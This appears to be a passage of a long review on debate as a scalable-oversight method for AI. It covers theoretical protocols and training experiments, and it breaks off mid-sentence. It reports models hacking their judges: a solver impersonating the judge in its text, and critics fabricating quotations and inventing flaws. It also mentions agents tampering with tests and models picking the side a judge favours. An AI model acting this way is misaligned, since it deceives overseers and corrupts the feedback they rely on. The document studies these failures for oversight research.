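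*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by banning arguments with hidden parts. The claimant has to write out its whole chain of reasoning in steps small enough for a person to check. The critic can then point to a wrong step, and the human judges only that step. An honest copy can win with a reasonable amount of computation even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed stays constant however long the argument is.

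This result depends on the competition between the copies. Classic theorems show that a weak verifier can check the work of a single powerful computer, but they no longer hold when the calculation depends on a black box such as human judgement. Two opposing debaters make efficient checking possible even in that case.

The drawback is that somebody must be able to write the full argument. For a large software change, the claimant would need to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection. Many good judgements lack such a complete argument.

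### Estimating instead of refuting

*Prover-estimator debate*, first published in 2025, lets the debaters skip most of the argument. The prover splits a claim into subclaims. The estimator doesn't have to find the false one, and only gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The two repeat this on smaller and smaller subclaims until a human can check one. In the last round the prover receives

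$$a\,(h - \hat p),$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimator's probability and $h$ is the human's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. The prover chooses $a = 1$ to say that the probability is too low, $-1$ to say that it is too high, and 0 to say that it is about right. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, all of which must be true, and exactly one is false, but neither copy knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and rejects the argument as a whole. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says its probability is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is

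$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

If all ten subclaims were true and the prover knew it, the prover would gain 0.1 every time. The estimator could stop losing by raising its probabilities, but it would then have to accept the whole argument. The prover also earns a reward at the start if the estimator's estimate for the original question agrees with the prover's answer.

The honest prover's win depends on the assumptions that it can answer every subclaim in its own argument and that the argument is *stable*, which means that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, an argument is $\rho$-stable if making each subclaim wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ makes the conclusion wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$.

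Suppose two thirds of published studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that most do. Overturning that conclusion would take flaws in about a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the supportive ones, so $\rho$ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has a $\rho$ of 100. If a prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even when the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake.

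The estimator's work also grows as $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so each claim has to be split into only a few. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found an error in the original theorem's definition of stability and corrected it for the 2026 version.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the earlier method. The critic can either win the debate by showing that the claimant's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or pick a subclaim to examine further. Suppose the claimant says that two thirds of the studies support the drug, when in fact most do not. At least a quarter of the studies it counts as supportive must then be misdescribed, so a critic that picks one of them at random has at least that chance of finding a false claim. If the claimant instead says that 50 of 99 studies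 support the drug, one error could reverse the result, so the critic objects that the argument is too sensitive.

With five levels of subclaims and a $\rho$ of 4, the critic catches a lie in at least one of every 1,024 debates on average. Repeating the debate a few thousand times would therefore almost certainly expose the lie, while checking every subclaim could mean looking at 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, subclaims.

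Prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy depends on how the prover lies. The newer protocol makes honesty the best strategy on each question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on these problems.

### Mistaken judges and juries

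All these protocols end with a person answering a small question, and the proofs assume that answer is correct. Stability gives some protection if the errors are random. If each final answer has a 1% chance of being wrong and $\rho$ is 4, the error is at most 4% one level up and 16% two levels up. But the judge's mistakes don't come up at random in a debate, because if people reliably misjudge one kind of question, a dishonest copy can steer the debate toward it.

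*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also distinguishes random from systematic human errors. Random errors should average out during training, so systematic ones are the main concern. Because human time is expensive, developers would also train a model to imitate the human judges. They would then have to limit how far the human judgements depart from reality and how far the model departs from the human judgements. The institute expects good human input to be one of the hardest requirements to meet. Its *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explores changes to the debate protocol that might partly make up for systematic errors.

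Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues also note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in ways people don't expect. A judge who trusts a debater because it has been right about hard questions may therefore miss its mistake on an easy one.

Irving and colleagues suggested using a majority vote of several judges. *Accord* (2026), a paper on settling disputes through a blockchain, gives the standard formula for such a jury, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each of $N$ jurors is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, an odd-sized jury reaches the right verdict with probability

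$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}.$$

The formula gives these results:

| One juror's chance of being right | Jury of 11 | Jury of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% |

A larger jury is more accurate if its judges are usually right, but less accurate if bias makes them usually wrong. In the earlier example, where a bias reduced the honest side's win rate to 45%, a jury of 101 would cut it to 16%, and training would teach dishonesty even faster.

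Jurors who share a bias also don't make independent errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured this in juries of repeated votes from one AI model. For the Qwen3 models, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 on one test. At a correlation of 0.95, eleven votes carry about as much information as one. Mixed juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

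Human and AI judges may respond to debate differently. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that people corrected their judgements through debate, while weaker AI models did not. UK AISI has asked whether giving more weight to confident judges would help, but this would work only if they are right more often.

Condorcet's theorem also assumes that one of the options is objectively correct, as *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) points out. People may dispute that assumption when the question is about values.

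### The last step in a dispute about values

When two copies debate what to tell the novelist's friend, many of their disagreements narrow much as the dispute about primes did. A disagreement over whether the plot stalls narrows to chapter nine, which the judge can read, and one over what publishers accept narrows to particular books. The copies may eventually agree on every fact and still disagree about whether honesty matters more than comfort in this case.

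One view is that the judge's answer at this point is correct by definition. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras take this view of drafting laws and contracts, where human judgement defines what is correct. On this view, the theory applies to values as it does to software. The debaters bring out the relevant facts and consequences, and the judge decides what conclusion they support. A model that began by flattering people could learn to be candid, because a judge outside the model can rule against its preference.

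Anyone who holds this view still has to specify whose judgement counts and under what conditions. If jargon or speaking order can change a verdict, they have to say which verdict defines the target. People may also disagree. When judgements vary at random, the 2023 theory requires the full checking procedure to accept a correct answer more than two thirds of the time and a wrong one less than a third. If a question depends on a single judgement on which people split 52 to 48, the procedure meets neither condition, and the theory doesn't define a right answer.

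The opposing view is that some disputes about values never reach a step on which both sides must agree. In the prime-counting debate, both copies accepted that the two halves had to add up to the whole. Li and colleagues likewise assume that everyone agrees at the start on a simple rule for combining subclaims into a conclusion. In the novelist's case, the copies disagree about that rule. One argues that a year of wasted effort outweighs a painful conversation, and the other argues the reverse. Splitting the question further produces smaller questions about how much each consideration should count, and the same disagreement can recur in each.

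In 2018, Irving and colleagues wrote that debate works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but that its success in general is unclear. They also doubted whether arguments would move people away from mistaken moral views. They proposed testing this by checking whether longer debates reduce bias on questions where people tend to be biased.

The stability requirement makes close moral decisions even harder. If the reasons for candour only slightly outweigh the reasons for comfort, a small change in one of them reverses the conclusion. Prover-estimator debate and its successor would reject the argument for candour as too sensitive to such changes, even if it were right.

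A debater could also argue that the question has no settled answer. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a copy that admits ignorance if it can defend that admission against its opponent. In the novelist's case, a copy could win by showing that the facts are clear but that reasonable people would still weigh them differently. Judges would have to reject this argument when it is false, because a model that could always win with it would have no incentive to answer questions.

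## What happens when debaters are trained to win over a judge?

The theory of debate describes an equilibrium between debaters who both play as well as they can. In practice, training rewards a model for winning over one particular judge. A model can win by being right or by learning which bad arguments the judge accepts. Researchers call the second *judge hacking*. The main training experiments have used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell the two apart.

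### Debates about a hidden story

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to debate questions about short stories. Two copies of the model could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. One copy defended the correct answer, the other a tempting wrong one, and each spoke twice.

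The judge then stated how confident it was in each answer, and that confidence became the reward, whether or not the answer was correct. At each turn the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the researchers continued the debate from each. They then used a version of DPO to train the model to favour the speech that left the judge more confident in that side.

Before this training, the model won 31% of its debates against copies from other stages of training. Afterwards it won 67%, and the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher. The researchers also trained models for *consultancy*, in which one copy argues for an assigned answer and nobody argues back. The consultants became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. The table shows the judge's average accuracy in each format:

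| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A debate | 77% |
| Speeches for both answers, written without seeing the other side's | 75% |
| The same speeches, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| One consultant | 68% |

The small gap between the top two rows suggests that refutation, the main mechanism in the theory, played little part. Single-turn debates, in which neither side could reply to the other, gave equally accurate verdicts. The judge seems to have gained mostly from seeing the evidence for both answers. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as untrained ones. Their success carried over to another judge, GPT-4o, far better than the consultants' did, so the consultants had probably learned some quirks of the judge they trained against.

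Arnesen and colleagues assigned the sides, so their model learned to argue for an answer without ever having to choose one. Developers who want a model to give better answers need a game in which it chooses which answer to defend.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Google DeepMind published such an experiment in August 2026, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played two roles. As the *solver*, it wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and as the *critic*, it argued against that solution. The judge, a smaller model (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) that stayed frozen throughout, read the exchange and decided whether the final answer was correct.

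The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If a share $r$ of the votes accepted the solution, the solver received $r$ and the critic received $1-r$. For example, six accepting votes gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This makes the game zero-sum in effect, like the preference game. The researchers used the true answers only to measure what was happening, not to set the reward.

The judge solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it. This imitates a future in which developers use an older model to train a more capable one.

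After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the same experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the pressure it creates makes the solver's answers correct.

Two other training runs served as comparisons. In one, the same judge graded the solver's answers without a critic, which is ordinary RLAIF. In the other, a program checked the solver's answers against the true ones, to show roughly how much the model could learn with perfect feedback.

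### How the lone solver fooled the judge

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments into its solutions that were written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also took unjustified shortcuts, adopted an authoritative tone, and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

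The researchers tracked this with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

$$\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Here the judge accepts $a$ of the correct solutions and rejects $b$ of them, and it accepts $c$ of the wrong solutions and rejects $d$. Perfect verdicts score 1 and random ones score about 0. In this invented example, the solver gets 70 of 100 problems right at both stages:

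| Stage | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Solver's average reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| After judge hacking | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

The solver's reward rises by a third, but its mathematics does not improve. Someone who saw only the reward would think training was going well.

### What the critic changed

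With a critic in the game, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak. The peak was also a little higher:

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Solver and judge | 72.6% |
| Solver, critic and judge | 74.7% |
| Solver and true answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers:

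$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63} \approx 0.45.$$

The difference in peak accuracy is only 2 percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider debate's stability more important. A developer could get 72.6% from the lone solver only by stopping training at the right moment, and would need an answer key to find that moment. Training for too long did much less harm with debate.

These results come from three runs of the lone solver, four of debate and one with the true answers. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning may therefore account for some of the delay in judge hacking, but it is less clear that it explains the higher peak.

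Simpler remedies failed. When the researchers asked the judge which of two solutions was better, as preference training usually does, the solver hacked the judge even faster. Asking for numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than having no critic.

Another result helps explain why judge hacking persists. With only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. The gap was smaller for the models trained on a judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that mathematical skills are specific to certain questions, while a judge's weaknesses may be the same on all of them. Every problem in the batch reinforces a trick that works on all of them, much as majority-vote training reinforces shared errors.

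### The critic's own tricks

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs with no limit on its visible text, its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solver's accuracy then collapsed.

The researchers responded by limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting points for exceeding the limit. The critic could still reason in private at any length. The word limits kept the game balanced, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way.

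The standard prompt instructed the critic to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because it was rewarded for getting solutions rejected, whether they were right or wrong. A critic with an openly adversarial prompt ended up behaving the same way. Both pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but they also quibbled about problem wording, such as whether the numbers had to be real. The critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

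The reward overrode the solver's instructions too, with a better result. In one test, the solver was instructed by its prompt to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, and sometimes it even wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. During training, it learned to ignore the prompt, and its peak accuracy came close to the usual level.

Training reversed an initial bad behaviour, which is part of the test for improvement. But the behaviour came from a prompt, which is a shallow source, and Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. The lone solver also recovered, so the correction came mainly from the judge's ability to recognise wrong answers.

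### An extra round for a weaker judge

To make the judge weaker relative to the players, the researchers switched off its private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. A solver trained without a critic now hacked the judge sooner, in some cases by writing "The judge is convinced" in its solution. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, making the solver nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. With the stronger judge, adding the reply brought no improvement.

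The arguments got worse. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than when the solver couldn't reply. The reply may help partly by offsetting the critic's advantage. The solver has to anticipate an attack that the critic can tailor to the finished solution.

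### Better solutions despite a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Wells, Velja and colleagues, who trained a solver and a critic with a similar design in 2026. In that experiment the solutions also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious attacks, and judge hacking got worse over the course of training. Kenton and colleagues describe these differences between the two designs:

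| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | An easier set that the model had nearly mastered |
| Judging the solutions | Also left room for improvement | Already close to perfect at the start |
| Restriction on the players | Short critiques | Short reasoning, 768 tokens (pieces of words) |

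Kenton and colleagues think Wells and colleagues shortened the reasoning to make the problems hard again. The easier problems may also have encouraged the spurious attacks. When nearly every solution is right, a critic that objects only to real errors seldom wins, so it does better by exaggerating.

It may seem odd that a solver can improve while its judge gets worse. It can because training depends on the *difference* between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose the judge accepts solutions at these rates:

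| Stage | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Advantage of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained critic | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Critic that attacks everything | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Critic that always wins | 0% | 0% | None |

In the middle row, the judge rejects most of the correct solutions, but the solver still does better by being right. In the last row, the solver gains nothing from being right, so training doesn't steer it toward correct solutions. The accuracy collapse that Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe fits this pattern, since the unrestricted critic was winning almost every debate.

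A dishonest critic may be tolerable if developers discard it after training and the judge still favours good solutions over bad ones. But the solver and the critic are the same model, so the training that improved its solutions also taught it to make up faults in others' solutions. Neither group's accuracy measure would show whether it also does this in other settings.

### Does the critic need to learn at all?

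A team at Arcadia Alignment, a research organisation, studied this question in 2026 with a cheaper substitute for training called *best-of-n*. A model writes many answers, and the researchers pick the one that scores highest among $n$ random draws. If a pool holds $N$ answers ranked from worst to best, the probability of picking the answer with rank $k$ is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

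The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above $k$, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below $k$. With 50 answers, the best one has a 2% chance of being picked with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. The researchers can therefore imitate stronger training by raising $n$, separately for the solver and the critic.

The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and up to 20 replies to each critique. Qwen3.6-35B judged the results.

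On the programming questions, selecting solutions for the judge's approval alone raised approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. On the visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. Letting the solver reply helped on the programming questions and the puzzles but hurt on the proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

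Selecting the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference to the solver's accuracy. An ordinary prompted critic provided nearly all the benefit. This seems to conflict with DeepMind's finding that a critic has to train alongside the solver, but the different methods may explain why. Best-of-n chooses among answers to one question at a time, so it can't discover a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. A solver can learn such a trick over a long training run, and a fixed critic can't adapt to it. Arcadia Alignment also warns that the best-of-n estimates are too noisy to detect a small benefit from a stronger critic.

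### When a critic's help is usable

If an ordinary critic can be enough, developers need to know which critics help which judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy for five pairs of models, without training any of them. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. In debate, another copy of the stronger model chose whether to agree or disagree with the solution, and the two copies then argued. In consultancy, only the proposer spoke. In both, the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

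The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378. Debate clearly helped three pairs:

| Proposer and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked the claims in consultancy | Judge checked the claims in debate |
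|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the claims itself, instead of summarising what the speakers said, in transcripts where it reached the right verdict.

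Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. Both conditions held for the three pairs that gained and failed for the two that didn't, so the experiment can't show which matters more. All five pairs had a model that was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone wasn't enough.

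Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the judge accepted them 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This is valuable for training because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to repeat them. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening had no measurable benefit, as in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment.

In a June 2026 post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team added mathematics problems and found that debate now beat consultancy in five of eight cases. In one of the new successes, with the gpt-oss models, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, but the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposed solution. Debate beat consultancy there only because the consultant's one-sided advocacy had misled the judge.

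The post also qualifies the claim that successful judges check the critic's arguments. On the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (how often it reached the right verdict) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must reflect harder questions, but the researchers suspect that the judge was often "rubber stamping" the critic's view. A judge that does this can be only as accurate as its critic, and training would give the critic an incentive to mislead it.

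A commenter objected that because the critic is free to agree, this is a form of assisted grading, not an adversarial debate, and the researchers accepted the point. In the DeepMind game, by contrast, the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution more often, so its opposition was weaker evidence that the solution was wrong.

The DeepMind results also show that a capable critic may struggle to persuade the judge. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on true answers, and it learned to classify solutions reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for bringing the frozen judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

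### A failed test of prover-estimator debate

The experiments so far used simple exchanges, without the repeated splitting of claims that the stronger theorems depend on. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models for prover-estimator debate, in which a prover splits a claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each one a probability. They mainly used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, on reading-comprehension questions like those of Arnesen and colleagues. Larger models checked the final subclaims.

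The estimator was trained to reduce the *Brier score*, $(y-p)^2$, where $p$ is its probability and $y$ is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. It showed no consistent improvement, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly below zero. Runs with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not improve either. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims were mostly unrelated to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

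Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. Their evidence for this is weak. The prover's KL divergence from its starting model stayed almost flat, so it had learned very little, whether honest or dishonest. In the main run it was updated only once every five iterations, for at most 100 iterations. The estimator's goal also differed from its goal in the theory, where it loses whatever the prover gains.

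Guan and Hou list the small models and shallow debates among the limitations. If a model can't split a claim sensibly, we can't tell from its debates whether the rules would reward it for splitting claims honestly. But the experiment does show that a theoretical equilibrium is no use if the model can't learn to reach it, which is a serious practical problem for a protocol this complicated.

### The answer key behind the experiments

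All these researchers had true answers to compare with the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues could therefore tell that the lone solver's rising reward was a bad sign, and Elasky and colleagues could distinguish a helpful critic from a merely convincing one. The answers also guided the design of the DeepMind game, although they were never used in the reward. Without them, anyone could still have seen that the unrestricted critic was winning nearly every debate, but not that the solver's mathematics was collapsing or that a 150-word limit fixed it.

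Suppose developers used the same game to train replies to the friend with the unpublishable novel. The solver writes a reply, the critic attacks it, and a frozen judge votes. The critic might point out that a flattering reply never mentions the stalled plot. It might also win by calling a candid reply cruel in capital letters. If that attack won often enough, the solver would learn to flatter. The reward curve could look the same as in a run where the solver was learning to be tactful and honest, and developers would have no true answers to compare with the verdicts.

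Kenton and colleagues also warn that in subjective domains a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely persuasive or flattering. They call the transfer to tasks without checkable answers the most critical open question. Carro and colleagues also consider the exploitation of judges an unsolved problem. Using human judges wouldn't solve it, since rhetoric also swayed the people who judged debates about detective stories in Liu and colleagues' study.

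Brown-Cohen and Kenton of the DeepMind team mainly hope to use debate to stop training from making a model's values worse, a more modest goal than teaching it better ones. A coding agent that earns rewards for tampering with its tests might learn the general lesson that the ends justify the means. If a critic exposed the tampering, the agent would lose the reward before the habit could spread. This use of debate suits the evidence better, because whether an agent altered a test file is a factual question that a judge can check.

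For subjective tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress with a more powerful judge that takes no part in the training. It could expose tricks that work only on the weaker judge, such as impersonation or writing in capital letters. It would help less in the novelist example if both judges rewarded flattery, because the solver could satisfy both by praising the book.

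## Can copies of a model argue or bargain their way to better values?

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates on questions with no answer key. They didn't train any models on the verdicts, but their results suggest what such training would reward.

### Debates with no correct answer

The researchers collected 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas. Examples include whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction, and whether a student should look up answers during an online exam.

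Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and each model's most common answer counted as its belief. The researchers then reworded the questions and dropped those on which any model changed its answer, leaving 145. They admit this is a weak measure of belief, since it shows only that a model answers consistently.

Before some of the debates, a model chose which side to defend. The researchers told it to convince the judge, and described a judge whose character clashed with the model's belief. For example, they told a model that put duty above revenge that the judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side this judge would favour, but rarely switched without the description. The judge was actually Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had instructions to be objective.

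When the models argued both sides of each question, all four were more persuasive on the side they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared single arguments by the same model, it rated the ones *against* that model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and produces more elaborate stories, though they doubt that this carries over from people to models. A simpler explanation is that the less popular side of a question, such as the case for cheating in an exam, needs more defending.

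The advantage in persuasion may also have little to do with how well the models argued. On average, about 85% of the judge's verdicts on a question favoured the same side, whoever was arguing for it. If the judge shared the debaters' beliefs, debaters would win more often when arguing for the side they believed, even if they argued both sides equally well.

### What training on the verdicts would reward

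If two copies of a model could choose their sides and received the judge's verdict as their reward, the easiest way to win would be to pick the side the judge already favoured. Both copies would learn to pick it, and neither would argue for the other side. They wouldn't need a description of the judge, because they could learn a frozen judge's preferences from thousands of rewards.

Developers could assign the sides instead. The model would still win more often when it argued for what it believed. This would help on factual questions, provided the model's beliefs are usually true, but on questions of value it would preserve whatever view the model started with.

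Debate can entrench whichever value a model starts with, even when the judge has no view of its own. Suppose the copy that defends the model's belief wins 57% of debates. Under the exponential update from the preference game, with a step size of 5, a model that starts out candid 60% of the time is candid 98% of the time after ten rounds. Likewise, one that starts out flattering 60% of the time ends up flattering 98% of the time.

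Scoring the same debate on the quality of its arguments would also be reasonable, but it would reward the opposite behaviour. A model that could choose its side would earn more by defending a position it did not believe.

Speaking order would distort the reward too. When the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument before replying, it won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings. Developers can fix this by having both sides write at the same time, but the other problems would remain.

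### Facts that people already have views on

Researchers need to know the correct answer to tell whether a debate improves a judge's opinion or only changes it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block airborne particles less well than surgical masks. People hold strong prior views on these claims, as they do on moral questions.

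The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. In each session, a judge questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single consultant, who argued for the right answer half the time. The debaters and consultants could all cite reference sources. The table shows how often the judges were right:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
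|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 percentage points. Its advantage over consultancy, in which a lone adviser argues for one answer, was clear for the mainstream group but not statistically significant for the sceptics. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

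In 2026, Carro and colleagues ran a similar test on less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and lab-grown models of embryos. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Among 92 people who judged a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. Among people who began with a false general belief about the subject, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong.

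Consultancy barely changed people's accuracy, which was 51% before and 49% after, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100. Training that used judges' confidence as a measure of success would have counted this as an improvement.

### Replacing the human judge

Rahman and colleagues offer some support for using models as judges instead of people. When they gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, it judged 78.5% of claims correctly after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves and 69.8% for GPT-4o without those details.

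The 2026 results are less encouraging. This table compares people with models that had no assigned beliefs:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
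| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of the models still ended with far higher scores than the people, but that was because they knew most of the answers before the debate began. Debate is meant to help a judge with questions it cannot answer alone.

Carro and colleagues tried to imitate that situation by instructing judges to hold a false belief about the subject. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. Some of these judges may have been following their prompts rather than making an honest mistake. Still, GPT-5.2 was the only model that debate had clearly helped when it had no assigned belief.

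A developer therefore can't assume that debate will correct an AI judge, and would have to test each model it might use as one. This is easy for factual questions, where checking verdicts against an answer key showed that debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate and Gemma less accurate, but questions of value have no answer key. If a model judge seldom changed its verdicts, as in the debates on moral questions, its own values would determine most of those verdicts.

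### From changed minds to better judgement

The results with human judges should carry over to the factual parts of a dispute about values, such as whether publishers would reject the friend's novel. But the finding that 21% of people switched to the right answer and 4% to the wrong one depends on knowing which answer is right. If the debate were about whether honesty should outweigh comfort, the same experiment would show only that a quarter of the judges had changed their minds. Carro and colleagues give this as a reason for leaving subjective questions out of their 2026 study. They write that a debate might shift people's beliefs on such questions, but that the shift would not show better judgement or provide a better training signal.

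Hearing both sides may be a better procedure even where nobody can check the result. People who heard a single consultant grew more confident without becoming more accurate, and the same might well happen on moral questions. This is a good reason to prefer debate to a single consultant, but a much weaker reason to train a model on the judge's verdicts, because training would also reward whatever else sways the judge.

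### Bargaining instead of winning

A debate needs a judge to pick the winner. In a negotiation, the two sides can settle the matter themselves, so their agreement might serve as part of the stand-in. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, tested this with Qwen3-14B. The team had previously trained models to judge their own answers by Collective Agency, a value that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. They now had two copies of a model negotiate towards it:

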